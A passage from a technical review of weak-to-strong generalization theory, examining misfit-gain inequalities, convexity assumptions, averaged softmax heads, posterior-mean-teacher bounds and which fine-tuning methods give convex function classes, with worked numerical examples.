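with C = (√2/γ) log(1/γ). Their proof has a gap, because it uses two different test functions where its first step requires a single one. The bound itself is correct, and a shorter argument gives a smaller constant. The difference between the two errors is the average of log(w/s) under the true label probabilities. Each of these logarithms is at most |w − s|/γ in size, and Pinsker's inequality limits |w − s| to √(KL(w‖s)/2) on each input. Averaging over the inputs gives C = 1/(γ√2).

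For γ = 0.01, the published constant is about 651 and the smaller one about 71. Even with the smaller constant, a misfit of 0.01 allows the loss to change by as much as 7 in either direction, so the bound is far too loose to predict a gain. It is informative mainly when the misfit is close to zero, where the student's loss must be close to the teacher's.

Yao and colleagues observed this limit when they trained students for more epochs on the teacher's labels. The students learned to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples. As the students fitted the weak labels more closely, their accuracy fell towards the teacher's. The largest GPT-2 model ended up below its teacher, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Overfitting to a finite set of weak labels could lower accuracy whether or not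 the class is convex, so the result doesn't show whether non-convexity contributed.

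## Does averaging several heads restore the guarantee for classifiers?

Averaging restores the misfit-gain inequality up to an error term that shrinks as the number of heads grows, but the proven bound on that term is too large to guarantee much with the numbers of heads tried so far. A single softmax head has no such guarantee for ordinary cross-entropy under any training loss, because the functions it can represent do not generally form a convex set in probability space. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore replace the student with a weighted average of *k* heads and train it with reversed KL. As *k* grows, these averages come closer to covering the convex hull of *V*, where the inequality holds.

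### What the averaged student computes

All *k* heads sit on the same frozen representation, and each gives its own probabilities v₁(x), …, v_k(x). The student outputs

s(x) = λ₁v₁(x) + … + λ_k v_k(x)

where the weights λ are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the heads and the weights together to minimise KL(s‖w). The student has to average probabilities, because averaging the logits of several linear heads only gives the logits of another linear head.

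Averaging just two heads changes the result in an example from the previous section. The strong representation maps two equally likely inputs to 1 and 2, so a head with slope *c* outputs σ(c) and σ(2c). The target has slope 2, and the teacher outputs (0.7, 0.4). With one head, reversed training made the student slightly worse than its teacher.

| Model | Outputs | Cross-entropy against g | Misfit | Gain |
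|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.683 | – | – |
| Student, one head | (0.502, 0.504) | 0.688 | 0.054 | −0.005 |
| Student, two heads | (0.587, 0.501) | 0.633 | 0.025 | 0.051 |

The better student puts about 0.58 of its weight on a head with slope −0.88 and the rest on a very steep head that outputs almost 1 on both inputs. Neither head is close to the target, and the first has a slope of the wrong sign. Their weighted average is the point in the hull nearest to the teacher, so the misfit-gain inequality applies to it.

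### The theorem

Theorem 4.3 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju covers two labels, and an appendix extends it to *c* labels. It has three conditions:

1. The target *g* lies in *V*, so a single head can represent it.
2. For each label *i*, take the largest value of 1/vᵢ(x) that any member of *V* reaches on input *x*, and average it over the inputs. This average, ρᵢ, must be finite.
3. The student's misfit is within some δ > 0 of the lowest that any average of *k* members can reach.

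For every *k* there is a δ for which these conditions imply

**XE(g‖s) ≤ XE(g‖w) − KL(s‖w) + O(√(c/k))**

With two labels, the error term is O(1/√k). The theorem makes no assumption about the teacher's accuracy or the shape of *V*. The proof doesn't require the heads to be linear or to share a representation, so the members of *V* could be entire fine-tuned networks. The student would then consist of *k* networks, whereas *k* linear heads on frozen features add little overhead.

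The second condition requires predicted probabilities to stay away from zero. Linear heads with unlimited weights violate it, because large enough weights push some probability arbitrarily close to zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest enforcing it with a penalty on large weights. The target *g* must also belong to *V*, so the condition rules out labels that are certain.

*On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a partial relaxation of the convexity assumption. The theorem no longer requires *V* to be convex, but the guarantee is for a student that generally lies outside *V*. The guarantee also depends on the direction of the loss. The hull is convex in probabilities but generally not in logits, so the theorem does not cover averaged heads trained with standard cross-entropy.

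### How the proof works

Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapt an argument that Assaf Zeevi and Ronny Meir used in 1997 to approximate probability densities by mixtures. The proof compares the student with *p*, the projection of *w* onto the closed convex hull of *V* under KL(·‖w).

**Step 1: use the full hull.** The hull is convex and contains *g*, so the theorem for convex classes gives

KL(g‖p) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(p‖w)

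It remains to show that an average of only *k* heads can stand in for *p*.

**Step 2: draw *k* heads at random.** The projection *p* is a weighted average of members of *V*, possibly very many of them, or a limit of such averages. Treat the weights as probabilities, draw *k* members independently and average them equally. The result varies from draw to draw, but its expected value is *p*. Its expected misfit exceeds that of *p* by

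E[ψ(average of the draws)] − ψ(p)

where ψ is the negative entropy, and all the terms that involve *w* cancel. Mulgund and Pabbaraju call the largest possible value of this difference the *Jensen approximation gap*. At least one draw must do no worse than the expected value, so some average of *k* members has a misfit within the gap of the best in the hull. Training can also choose unequal weights, which can only lower the misfit further.

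**Step 3: bound the gap.** Consider a single input, and let aᵢ be the largest inverse probability that any member of *V* gives label *i*. The second derivative of z log z is 1/z, which is at most aᵢ, so ψ bends upward no faster than the quadratic ½Σaᵢzᵢ². The gap is therefore at most ½Σaᵢ times the variance of the averaged probability of label *i*. Averaging *k* independent draws divides the variance by *k*, and a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼. This gives

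gap ≤ (1/8k) · Σaᵢ

Averaging over the inputs replaces each aᵢ by ρᵢ. If there are two labels and their probabilities are between 0.05 and 0.95, both inverse probabilities are at most 20. With 100 heads, the excess misfit is then at most 0.05.

**Step 4: show that the student is close to *p*.** The student belongs to the hull, so the convex inequality applies with *s* in place of the target:

KL(s‖p) ≤ KL(s‖w) − KL(p‖w)

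The right side is the excess misfit from step 3, plus whatever training fails to remove. The squared-loss proof for finite samples used the same step, but here the convexity comes from the hull.

**Step 5: compare the losses against the truth.** The difference between KL(g‖s) and KL(g‖p) is at most the average, over inputs, of the largest difference between log sᵢ and log pᵢ. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two probabilities by √(2·KL(s‖p)), and dividing by the smallest probability involved converts this into a bound on the logarithms. Together with the earlier steps, this leads to

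KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(s‖w) + (1/8k)Σρᵢ + ρ^(3/2)·√(c/(4k))

where ρ is the largest of the ρᵢ, and an extra term for imperfect training can be as small as desired.

The first error term is of order 1/k because it is a variance. The random averages typically deviate from *p* by an amount on the order of 1/√k, but these deviations cancel to first order, leaving only their squares. The second term is of order 1/√k because the loss against the truth is not minimized at *p*, so moving 1/√k away from *p* can change the loss by a similar amount.

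Heads drawn at random would avoid this larger error on average, because their deviations also cancel in the loss against the truth. But training selects the *k* heads that best fit the weak labels, so the proof has to allow for a deviation that points away from the target. Mulgund and Pabbaraju leave open whether the 1/√k rate can be improved.

The proof also has a gap in step 5, where it replaces the inverse probabilities inside a product with their means ρᵢ. This is not valid in general, because the inverse probabilities depend on the input. The argument works if the probabilities have a positive lower bound that holds for every input, or if the largest inverse probability has a finite mean square. If only the means are finite, the error still tends to zero as *k* grows, but this argument does not establish the 1/√k rate. The main version of the theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs,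 so the rate holds, but the constant may have to be larger.

### How many heads the theorem asks for

The next table gives the two error terms for two labels when every member of *V* outputs probabilities above a fixed floor. For comparison, a classifier that always outputs ½ has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

| Smallest probability allowed | Error term with 100 heads | Heads needed for an error of 0.1 |
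|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | about 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | about 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 71 | about 50 million |

So with 100 heads, the proven error is larger than any realistic gain. Numerical calculations by Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest that, for two labels, the factor ρ^(3/2)/2 could fall to ρ/2. With a floor of 0.05 and 100 heads, this would reduce the larger term from 6.3 to 1.4, which is still too large.

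The error grows faster than √(c/k) as the number of labels *c* increases. The *c* probabilities sum to one, so ρ can't be smaller than *c*, and the second error term is at least c²/(2√k). With 100 labels and 100 heads, that is 500. The theorem still shows that the error vanishes for a fixed class as *k* grows, but it would take experiments to find out whether 100 heads are enough in practice.

### Synthetic tasks

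Mulgund and Pabbaraju built their synthetic tasks much as Charikar and colleagues had. A randomly initialised network with five hidden layers maps 8 inputs to 16 features, and a random softmax head on those features defines each task. They pretrained a two-layer weak model and an eight-layer strong model on 10 such tasks, with 2,000 examples each, then froze both representations.

For each of 100 new tasks, they trained the weak model, a single head on the weak representation, on 2,000 correctly labelled examples with standard cross-entropy. The weak model then labelled 2,000 fresh inputs, and the strong model learned from these labels with k = 100 heads and reversed KL. They repeated the experiment with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes and measured both sides of the inequality on new data.

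The gain roughly equaled the misfit for every number of labels, with more scatter at 100 labels. The averaged heads therefore behaved much like unrestricted linear regression.

Charikar and colleagues had already found that gain followed misfit on similar tasks with a single sigmoid head and squared error, so this doesn't show that averaging was necessary. The bound is also pessimistic, since the agreement held at 100 labels, where the theorem allows an error of at least 500.

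### Language and image datasets

The language experiments used four classification datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science exam questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model was the teacher, and GPT-2 medium, large and XL were the students. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the teacher's head on half of the training data with correct labels, then used it to label the other half. They trained each student on those labels with 100 heads and a penalty on large weights.

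Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. Within each dataset, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. On SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, accuracy never fell as the students got larger, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju do not report the same for BoolQ. They left out a fifth dataset, on preferences between chatbot replies, because in earlier results no model seemed to beat random guessing on it.

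For images, the teacher was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the students were ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8. Both students used representations from DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. On both CIFAR-10 (10 labels) and ImageNet (1,000 labels), the student with the larger misfit had lower loss and higher accuracy.

These trends rest on three students per language dataset and two per image dataset. Each student was trained from 10 random starting points, but the teacher was trained only once, so the reported spread doesn't show how much the results depend on the teacher.

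Misfit and gain rose together, but misfit was consistently larger. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this gap largely to the failure of realizability. The method may contribute to that failure, because the dataset labels are definite answers and the weight penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero also prevents the student from representing certainty.

Measuring errors against *v*, the best strong model they could train on correct labels, brought the gain much closer to the misfit.

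The two measurements of gain are related by

gain against *g* = gain against *v* + E[Σ(gᵢ − vᵢ)·log(sᵢ/wᵢ)]

The gain against *v* matched the misfit but the true gain fell short of it, so the last term must have been mostly negative. This means that moving away from the teacher tended to make the student worse on the part of the labels that the best strong model could not reproduce. The student therefore gave up some correct information that the teacher had, which cannot be detected from the misfit. The improved match supports the realizability explanation, but anyone using the method wants a lower loss on the true labels, and the misfit overestimated the gain on those labels.

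### What varying the number of heads measures

With *k* = 1 the student is an ordinary softmax head trained with reversed KL, so comparing different values of *k* is the most direct test of the effect of non-convexity. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the largest student for each dataset with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. The difference between misfit and gain fell consistently as *k* increased on every dataset except ImageNet, and beyond some point adding more heads changed little.

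They suspect that ImageNet was an exception because its 1,000 labels dominate the error term when *k* is at most 100. This is possible, but a large upper bound allows a large discrepancy but does not imply one. The synthetic tasks with 100 labels satisfied the inequality closely, even though their bound was also useless. Failed realizability or incomplete training could explain the ImageNet result just as well.

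The improvement on the other datasets also has several possible explanations. Averaging brings the student's class closer to a convex set, as in the theorem. It also lets the student represent targets that a single head cannot, which reduces the error from failed realizability. Finally, it lets the student fit the weak labels more closely, which shrinks the misfit whether or not the student becomes more accurate. For example, a student that copies its teacher exactly has zero misfit and zero gain, so there is no difference between them.

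The last effect can remove an improvement. In the two-input class, suppose the teacher outputs (0.75, 0.8) and the target has slope 0.8, which gives outputs of about (0.69, 0.83). A single head trained with reversed KL finds a slope of 0.806 and removes more than 99% of the teacher's excess loss of 0.006. Two heads can reproduce the teacher exactly, so the gain falls to zero. The difference between misfit and gain is almost zero in both cases, so it doesn't show that the improvement has disappeared.

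With a single feature and heads of the form σ(az + b), averages of enough heads can approximate any teacher whose probability never falls as the feature rises. A single head can only fit a sigmoid to such a teacher's labels, which could correct some of the teacher's errors if the target is also a sigmoid. The full hull can also match the irregular labels, so a student trained over it can copy those errors. A plot of the student's loss against *k* would therefore be more informative than the difference alone, and measuring the errors against *v* at each *k* would reduce the influence of failed realizability.

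### Training the averaged student

The theorem requires the student to come close to the lowest possible misfit, which is hard to check. The misfit is convex in the student's outputs but not in the weights that training adjusts. With two labels, an average of *k* sigmoid heads is a neural network with *k* hidden units, whose output weights are positive and sum to one. Even with *k* = 1, reversed KL gives a non-convex problem, whereas standard cross-entropy on one linear head is convex. If training ends with a misfit η above the minimum, the same proof adds a term of order √η to the bound on the loss.

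Mulgund and Pabbaraju say this difficulty may be one reason their accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues on the same language datasets. The other possible reason they give is that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, not just the heads.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the averaged ViT-B/8 student taught by AlexNet exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for a single head with standard cross-entropy. But the two methods differ in the number of heads and the direction of the KL divergence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* reports that reversed losses beat standard ones in most of its settings without any averaging, so the change of loss could explain some or all of the advantage. Mulgund and Pabbaraju leave a systematic comparison of the two methods to future work.

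Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently. In the first example, the single-head student has a higher cross-entropy than its teacher, but it predicts the more probable label on both inputs, while the teacher does so on only one. The student's accuracy is 93% and the teacher's is 45%. Choosing *k* by test loss may therefore give a different value than choosing it by accuracy.

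## Does averaging over possible teachers remove the assumption?

Averaging over possible teachers gives an inequality that holds for every class *V*, convex or not, but it contains an extra term that can be larger than the misfit. Xu and colleagues present their result as removing both the convexity and realizability assumptions from misfit-based theory. Whether the inequality guarantees a gain depends on how close the student is to a particular average of teachers, and the inequality doesn't imply that the two are close.

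### Random teachers and students

Theorem 1 concerns one teacher and its student, whereas Xu and colleagues treat both as random. The teacher depends on its labelled training examples and on random choices during training. The student depends on the teacher's labels, the inputs used to train it and its starting point. Repeating the procedure many times gives a distribution of pairs (*w*, *s*), while the target *g* stays fixed. The weak error, student error and misfit are now averages over these pairs as well as over the inputs.

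Many different teachers might have produced a given student. Their average, weighted by how probable each teacher is given that student, is the *posterior mean teacher*:

w̄(x) = E[w(x) | s]

For example, if two equally likely teachers output 0.2 and 0.6 on some input and both lead to the same student, then w̄ is 0.4 on that input.

For squared loss, Corollary 5.1 of Xu and colleagues is

**student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2·√(student error)·d**

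where *d* is the root mean squared distance between the student and its posterior mean teacher. The last term is the residual. If the student equals its posterior mean teacher, the residual is zero and the average gain is exactly the average misfit.

The corollary is a special case of their Theorem 4.1, which covers any Bregman divergence and both orders of its arguments. Writing ‖·‖ for the root mean square over inputs and pairs, and a star for dual coordinates, the theorem gives

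D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w) + ‖g − s‖·‖s\* − E[w\* | s]‖

D(s, g) ≤ D(w, g) − D(w, s) + ‖g\* − s\*‖·‖s − E[w | s]‖

For KL divergence, the first line compares the student with an average of the teachers' logits, and the second with an average of their probabilities. The second line uses the same error and misfit as the mirror inequality, so it is also useless if the true labels are certain.

### Where the residual comes from

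The squared-loss result follows from the identity gain = misfit − 2c, where *c* is the cross term E[(w − s)(g − s)].

1. The identity holds for each pair, so it also holds on average over all pairs.
2. For a given student and input, g − s is a fixed number and only *w* still varies. Replacing *w* by its average w̄ therefore leaves the mean cross term unchanged:

   average gain = average misfit − 2E[(w̄ − s)(g − s)]
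3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The last term can therefore reduce the gain by at most 2·d·√(student error).

These steps don't depend on any property of *V* or on how the student was trained. The inequality holds even for a student trained on unrelated labels, so it is informative about training only if the residual is small.

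Xu and colleagues relate this to Theorem 1 in their Remark A.1. If *V* is convex, the cross term is zero or negative for every pair, so its average is too. The equation in step 2 then gives the misfit-gain inequality, averaged over teachers. This also requires realizability and exact training, as in the original proof.

Step 3 loses this connection because it replaces a term that may be negative with a residual that never is. In the first two-input example, with unrestricted slopes, the weak error was 5, and the misfit and the student error were both 2.5. With that single teacher, the cross term is zero but the residual is 5, so the corollary only limits the student error to 7.5. Theorem 1 is therefore a special case of the exact equation but not of the published bound, even for linear regression.

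### When the student reveals its teacher

If there is only one possible teacher, or if the student reveals which teacher it had, then the posterior mean teacher is simply the teacher. In that case *d*² equals the misfit, and the residual is

2·√(student error × misfit)

In the class of cosines, the teacher with a phase error of 57 degrees had a weak error of 0.45, a misfit of 0.405 and a student error of 0.45. The residual was 0.854, so the bound allows a student error of up to 0.899, which is above the teacher's 0.45. The bound holds, but it doesn't show that the student is no worse than its teacher.

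Even the figure of 0.899 requires knowing the student error, which appears on both sides of the inequality. Solving for it gives

student error ≤ (√(weak error) + √misfit)²

which is the earlier bound from the triangle inequality. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, follow similar definitions for reward models but average over prompts and responses instead of teachers, and they arrive at this bound, which never guarantees a gain. They use it to choose quantities to monitor, and report that the variance of the strong model's confidence was most strongly associated with confident mistakes on examples where the weak model was uncertain.

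Making the teachers random does not necessarily remove the need for the convexity assumption. Suppose every cosine teacher has an amplitude of 0.1 and a random phase. The student copies the phase, which identifies the teacher, so the residual is as large as it would be with one teacher.

Something similar could happen with neural networks. Weak labels influence very many weights, so a student's weights may identify its teacher among all those that training could have produced. Randomness in the student's training would make this identification less reliable. The proof also works if w̄ depends only on the student's function rather than its weights, and this change can only make *d* smaller. But the function's values on many inputs may identify the teacher almost as well as the weights do.

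### How close the student has to be

The misfit splits into two parts:

misfit = d² + v

Here *v* is the variance that remains among the possible teachers once the student is known. Substituting this into the corollary and completing the square gives

**√(student error) ≤ √(weak error − v) + d**

Weak error − v is the error of the posterior mean teacher, so the corollary amounts to a triangle inequality between the student, its posterior mean teacher and the target. Averaging the teachers removes the part of their error that varies between them, so a student close to that average also has lower error.

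The formula guarantees an average gain only when the student is very close. If the remaining variance is 20% of the weak error, *d*² must be below about 1.1% of the weak error.

To guarantee that the student improves, the residual must be smaller than the misfit. Xu and colleagues observe that the residual tends to zero if the misfit does, and describe this as guaranteeing improvement, but the residual can still be larger than the misfit. When the student reveals its teacher, the residual shrinks only like the square root of the misfit. For example, a cosine teacher with an amplitude of 0.99 and a phase error of 20 degrees has a misfit of 0.00005 and a residual of about 0.0035, which is 70 times larger, and the student is slightly worse than this teacher. Xu and colleagues then ask when the misfit can stay positive while the residual vanishes, and address this with a ridge-regression example.

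Averaging also leaves any error that all the teachers share. In a summary for general readers, Xu and colleagues advise that a student should learn "the common signal behind weak supervision", but a mistake that every teacher makes is also common to them. Li and Cai make the related point that disagreements among several supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, a student that cannot represent a systematic error may remove it even if every teacher makes it.

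### A non-convex class with no residual

The residual vanishes for some non-convex classes, such as the cosines if the teachers are chosen suitably. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives such a class.

Suppose the teacher's amplitude is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, whatever its phase. The student always has an amplitude of 1 and the teacher's phase, so it gives no information about the teacher's amplitude. The average of the two possible teachers equals the student, so the residual is zero.

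| Phase error | Gain, amplitude 0.1 | Gain, amplitude 1.9 | Average gain | Average misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 57° | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 90° | −0.495 | 1.305 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 180° | −1.395 | 2.205 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The average gain equals the average misfit at every phase, even though the class is not convex. Half of the students are still worse than their teachers when the phase error is 90 degrees or more. This is consistent with the converse of Theorem 1, which is about a guarantee that holds for every teacher.

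A finite class can also have a zero residual. When k-means clustering has converged, each centre is the average of the data points assigned to it. If the points are the teachers and the centres are the members of *V*, each student equals its posterior mean teacher.

So averaging can replace the condition on the shape of *V* with a condition on how the teachers are distributed around it. In the cosine example, teachers whose amplitudes are too large have to balance those whose amplitudes are too small. This fails if all the weak teachers have amplitudes below 1. Someone with a single teacher also can't use the average to determine which row and column of the table applies to them.

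### The ridge-regression example

Xu and colleagues prove that the residual vanishes in one setting. The teacher is a linear function of *d_w* input coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1/*d_w*. Its weights come from a normal distribution with mean vector *m* and variance *B* per weight. The student multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix to get *d_s* features, then fits a linear head to *n* weak labels by ridge regression.

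All three numbers grow together, with *d_s*/*d_w* tending to infinity and *n*/*d_w* tending to a constant γ₂ between 0 and 1. The student therefore has far more features than the teacher has weights, but fewer labels than the teacher has weights. In this limit, Theorem 5.1 shows that

misfit → B(1 − γ₂)

and Corollary 5.2 shows that the residual tends to zero. The average gain is then B(1 − γ₂) as well. With B = 1 and a quarter as many labels as teacher weights, it is 0.75.

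Xu and colleagues note that the student's class in this example is convex. With at least as many features as input coordinates, it contains every linear function, including the teacher. A student with unlimited labels and no ridge penalty would match the teacher exactly. The misfit exists because *n* labels determine the teacher's weights in only *n* directions, and the student's output is nearly zero in the others. Zeinalpour and Najafi study the same kind of bottleneck, which does not depend on the shape of *V*. Xu and colleagues say the example extends to nonlinear networks through an existing analysis of random features. If the random features stay fixed and training changes only a linear head, that class would be convex too.

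The theorem also assumes that the squared length of *m* stays below a constant as the number of weights, *d_w*, grows. The average teacher's mean squared output is that squared length divided by *d_w*, so it tends to zero. The random part of the teacher's output has mean square *B*, which does not shrink, so in the limit the teachers' labels are entirely noise. For any target of fixed size, a model that always outputs zero would be more accurate than both the teacher and the student.

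The result changes if the teachers carry a signal. Let the average teacher have a fixed mean squared output *S*, and let the target be that average teacher. With the same limits as before, the weak error is *B* and

- misfit → (1 − γ₂)(B + S)
- student error → γ₂B + (1 − γ₂)S
- gain → (1 − γ₂)(B − S)

The table gives the values for B = 1 and γ₂ = 0.25.

| Signal *S* | Weak error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
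|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 | −0.75 |

Only the first row satisfies the theorem's assumptions. In the other rows, the student discards signal along with noise, and it does worse than its teacher when the signal is stronger than the noise. The gain is smaller than the misfit by 2(1 − γ₂)S, so the residual must be at least that large, no matter how many features the student has. The last row doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the student in that row fits only a limited sample.

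The example therefore does not show that a larger student approaches its posterior mean teacher when the teachers are informative, and it is not evidence about non-convex classes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sharpest results depend on the ridge setting, and attribute this to the limited theory of non-convex models.

### What the ensemble experiments test

Xu and colleagues did experiment with non-convex classes, fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen models. The smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger ones, and Qwen-1.8B taught the 7B and 14B versions, to classify Amazon reviews and Twitter messages by sentiment.

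The experiment on Amazon reviews used five separate sets of 10,000 examples. Half of each set trained a teacher on correct labels, and the other half supplied inputs for weak-to-strong training. Each run was repeated with four random seeds. The experiment on Twitter messages used three sets of 14,000 examples and five seeds.

The posterior mean teacher is generally impossible to compute, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with an ensemble. They averaged the log-probabilities of several teachers, rescaled the result into probabilities and trained students on those labels. On the Amazon reviews, these students consistently had lower test loss than students of individual teachers, but the difference narrowed as the students got larger. Xu and colleagues interpret the narrowing as larger students approaching their posterior mean teacher.

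This experiment tests whether averaging teachers helps by comparing students of an ensemble with students of single teachers. It doesn't test the inequality, which compares students with their own teachers. The inequality is a mathematical fact, so the useful empirical question is whether the residual is smaller than the misfit. The two loss curves don't show whether it is, and Xu and colleagues report neither quantity for these runs.

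The ensemble also differs from the posterior mean teacher, because it averages over all teachers, while the posterior mean gives more weight to those likely to have produced the student in question. If the student identifies its teacher, the posterior mean is that teacher alone. A separate theorem in the appendix uses the ensemble, but its misfit compares each student with an unrelated teacher, so it can be positive without any improvement. For example, if the "student" is another teacher trained in the same way, the average gain is zero, but the misfit for squared loss is twice the variance among teachers.

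Ensembles also have more ordinary advantages. An ensemble of all five Amazon teachers would draw on 25,000 correct labels, against 5,000 for each teacher alone, and averaging reduces random variation in the labels. Li and Cai show that, for a student whose output depends linearly on its labels, training on averaged labels gives the same result as averaging the separately trained students. Under squared loss, the ensemble's student therefore has a lower loss than the single-teacher students have on average, and the difference equals the variance among them. This holds whether or not any student beats its own teacher. The outputs of fine-tuned networks do not depend linearly on their labels, but an ensemble may help them for similar reasons.

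The reported split of the loss into bias and variance suggests a better test. Bias here is the error of the average prediction over repeated runs, and variance is the extra loss from differences between runs. Bias made up most of the students' loss, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. Xu and colleagues contrast this with *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the gain in a regression setting to lower variance.

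If the residual were zero, students and teachers would have the same average prediction and therefore the same bias, so any gain would have to come from lower variance. Larger students could still reduce their bias, but only to the teachers' level. Bias below that level would mean that the residual isn't zero and that the students are correcting errors their teachers share. Comparing the students' bias with the teachers' would therefore show whether the posterior mean teacher can explain the improvement. The largest student wasn't always the best, as Qwen-14B had a higher loss than Qwen-7B on the Amazon reviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very capable student may reduce the misfit so far that little gain remains.

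## Which ways of fine-tuning give a convex class, and do students outside it still gain?

Two conditions of Theorem 1 depend on the fine-tuning method. The set *V* of functions the student can produce must be convex, and training must find the member of *V* nearest to the teacher. The table shows which common methods meet each condition, assuming unlimited weak labels and perfect optimisation.

| Fine-tuning method | Is *V* convex? | Is the student the nearest member of *V*? |
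|---|---|---|
| Linear last layer, squared loss | Yes | Yes |
| Same, with an upper limit on the length of the weight vector | Yes | Yes |
| Same, with a penalty on long weight vectors | Yes | No |
| Same, stopped early | Yes | No |
| Linear last layer with softmax, cross-entropy | In logits only | Yes, in KL divergence |
| Low-rank updates, squared loss | Generally not | Yes |
| All weights, squared loss | Generally not | Yes, if a nearest member exists |

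An upper limit on the length of the weight vector keeps *V* convex, because the average of two vectors within the limit is also within it. The target's weights must then be within the limit too. Fixing the length exactly does not guarantee convexity, since the class of cosines used earlier has weight vectors of length one and is not convex.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only an update of rank at most *r*, which needs far fewer parameters than a full update. The average of two rank-*r* updates can have rank 2*r*, so the permitted updates do not form a convex set. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs and two outputs, its pretrained matrix is zero, and updates may have rank at most one. The target is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, and the teacher is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and 0.5. If the inputs are uncorrelated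 with mean zero and variance one, the best rank-one fit to the teacher keeps the 0.5 entry and replaces the 0.4 entry with zero. The weak error is 0.61, the misfit is 0.16 and the student error is 1.25, about twice the teacher's. LoRA was also tested in the original OpenAI experiments as a way to stop students from copying weak labels, but it gave no improvement at any rank.

Full fine-tuning lets all the weights vary, so it falls under the result of Petersen and colleagues described earlier, that the functions of a fixed-size network do not form a convex set. The possible weight settings do form a convex set, but averaging the weights of two nonlinear networks does not generally average their outputs. A deep network with no nonlinearities and no narrow layers is an exception. It can compute every linear map, so its *V* is convex even though training its weights is a non-convex problem.

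### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty or early stopping leaves *V* convex, but the student is no longer the projection of the teacher onto *V*. In the first two-input example, the target had slope 1, the teacher output (4, 3), and the unrestricted student had slope 2. Adding a penalty of β times the squared slope lowers the student's slope to 5/(2.5 + β). Gradient descent that starts from zero with small steps passes through the same slopes as it approaches 2, so the next table covers both methods.

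| Student's slope | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.125 | 0.625 | 4.375 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8.125 | 0.625 | 4.375 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The gain is at least the misfit as long as the student's slope is 1 or more. As the slope falls below 1, the misfit keeps growing while the gain shrinks, so a large misfit may only mean that the penalty was too strong or that training stopped too soon.

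This pattern holds for penalties in general. The penalised student fits the weak labels at least as well as any other head whose weight vector is no longer than its own, because any such head that fit better would also have a lower penalised loss. The student is therefore the projection of the teacher onto a smaller convex set, the heads with weight vectors no longer than the student's. Theorem 1 then holds for every target in that set. A target with a longer weight vector may be outside it, and the misfit alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

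### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear problem

One argument for applying the convex theory to full fine-tuning is that the weights of a large pretrained model change very little. Let f(x; θ₀) be the pretrained model's output on input *x*. After a small change δ in the weights,

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ

The gradient on the right does not depend on δ, so it acts as a fixed vector of features, one for each weight in the network, and δ acts as a linear head on those features. If the approximation were exact, *V* would be the set of all functions equal to the pretrained function plus a linear combination of the gradient features, which is a convex set. Researchers call the regime where the approximation holds the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime, after the matrix of dot products between the gradient features of different inputs. If the matrix stays constant during training, the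 features do too, up to a rotation.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear heads on fixed representations and cite the NTK regime as one reason the analysis should apply to fine-tuned language models. They study the squared distance between two versions of the strong model, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct labels. With unrestricted linear heads and unlimited data, both are projections onto the same *V*, so this distance is the size of the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce. From this they derive a measure that needs only the weak and strong models' representations, not task labels. They report that it correlates strongly with student performance across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, including models with all weights fine-tuned.

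This supports the linear account only indirectly, because a formula derived for linear heads can rank students correctly even if the real class is far from convex. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the students also have a penalty on their weights, so Theorem 1 would cover only some targets even if the linear account were exact.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives more direct evidence by tracking the kernel itself. It reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but stays almost proportional to the initial kernel, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in one example. The paper takes this to mean that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. However, a similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for a component in new directions with about 14% of the matrix's norm, and the teacher's errors could matter most in those directions.

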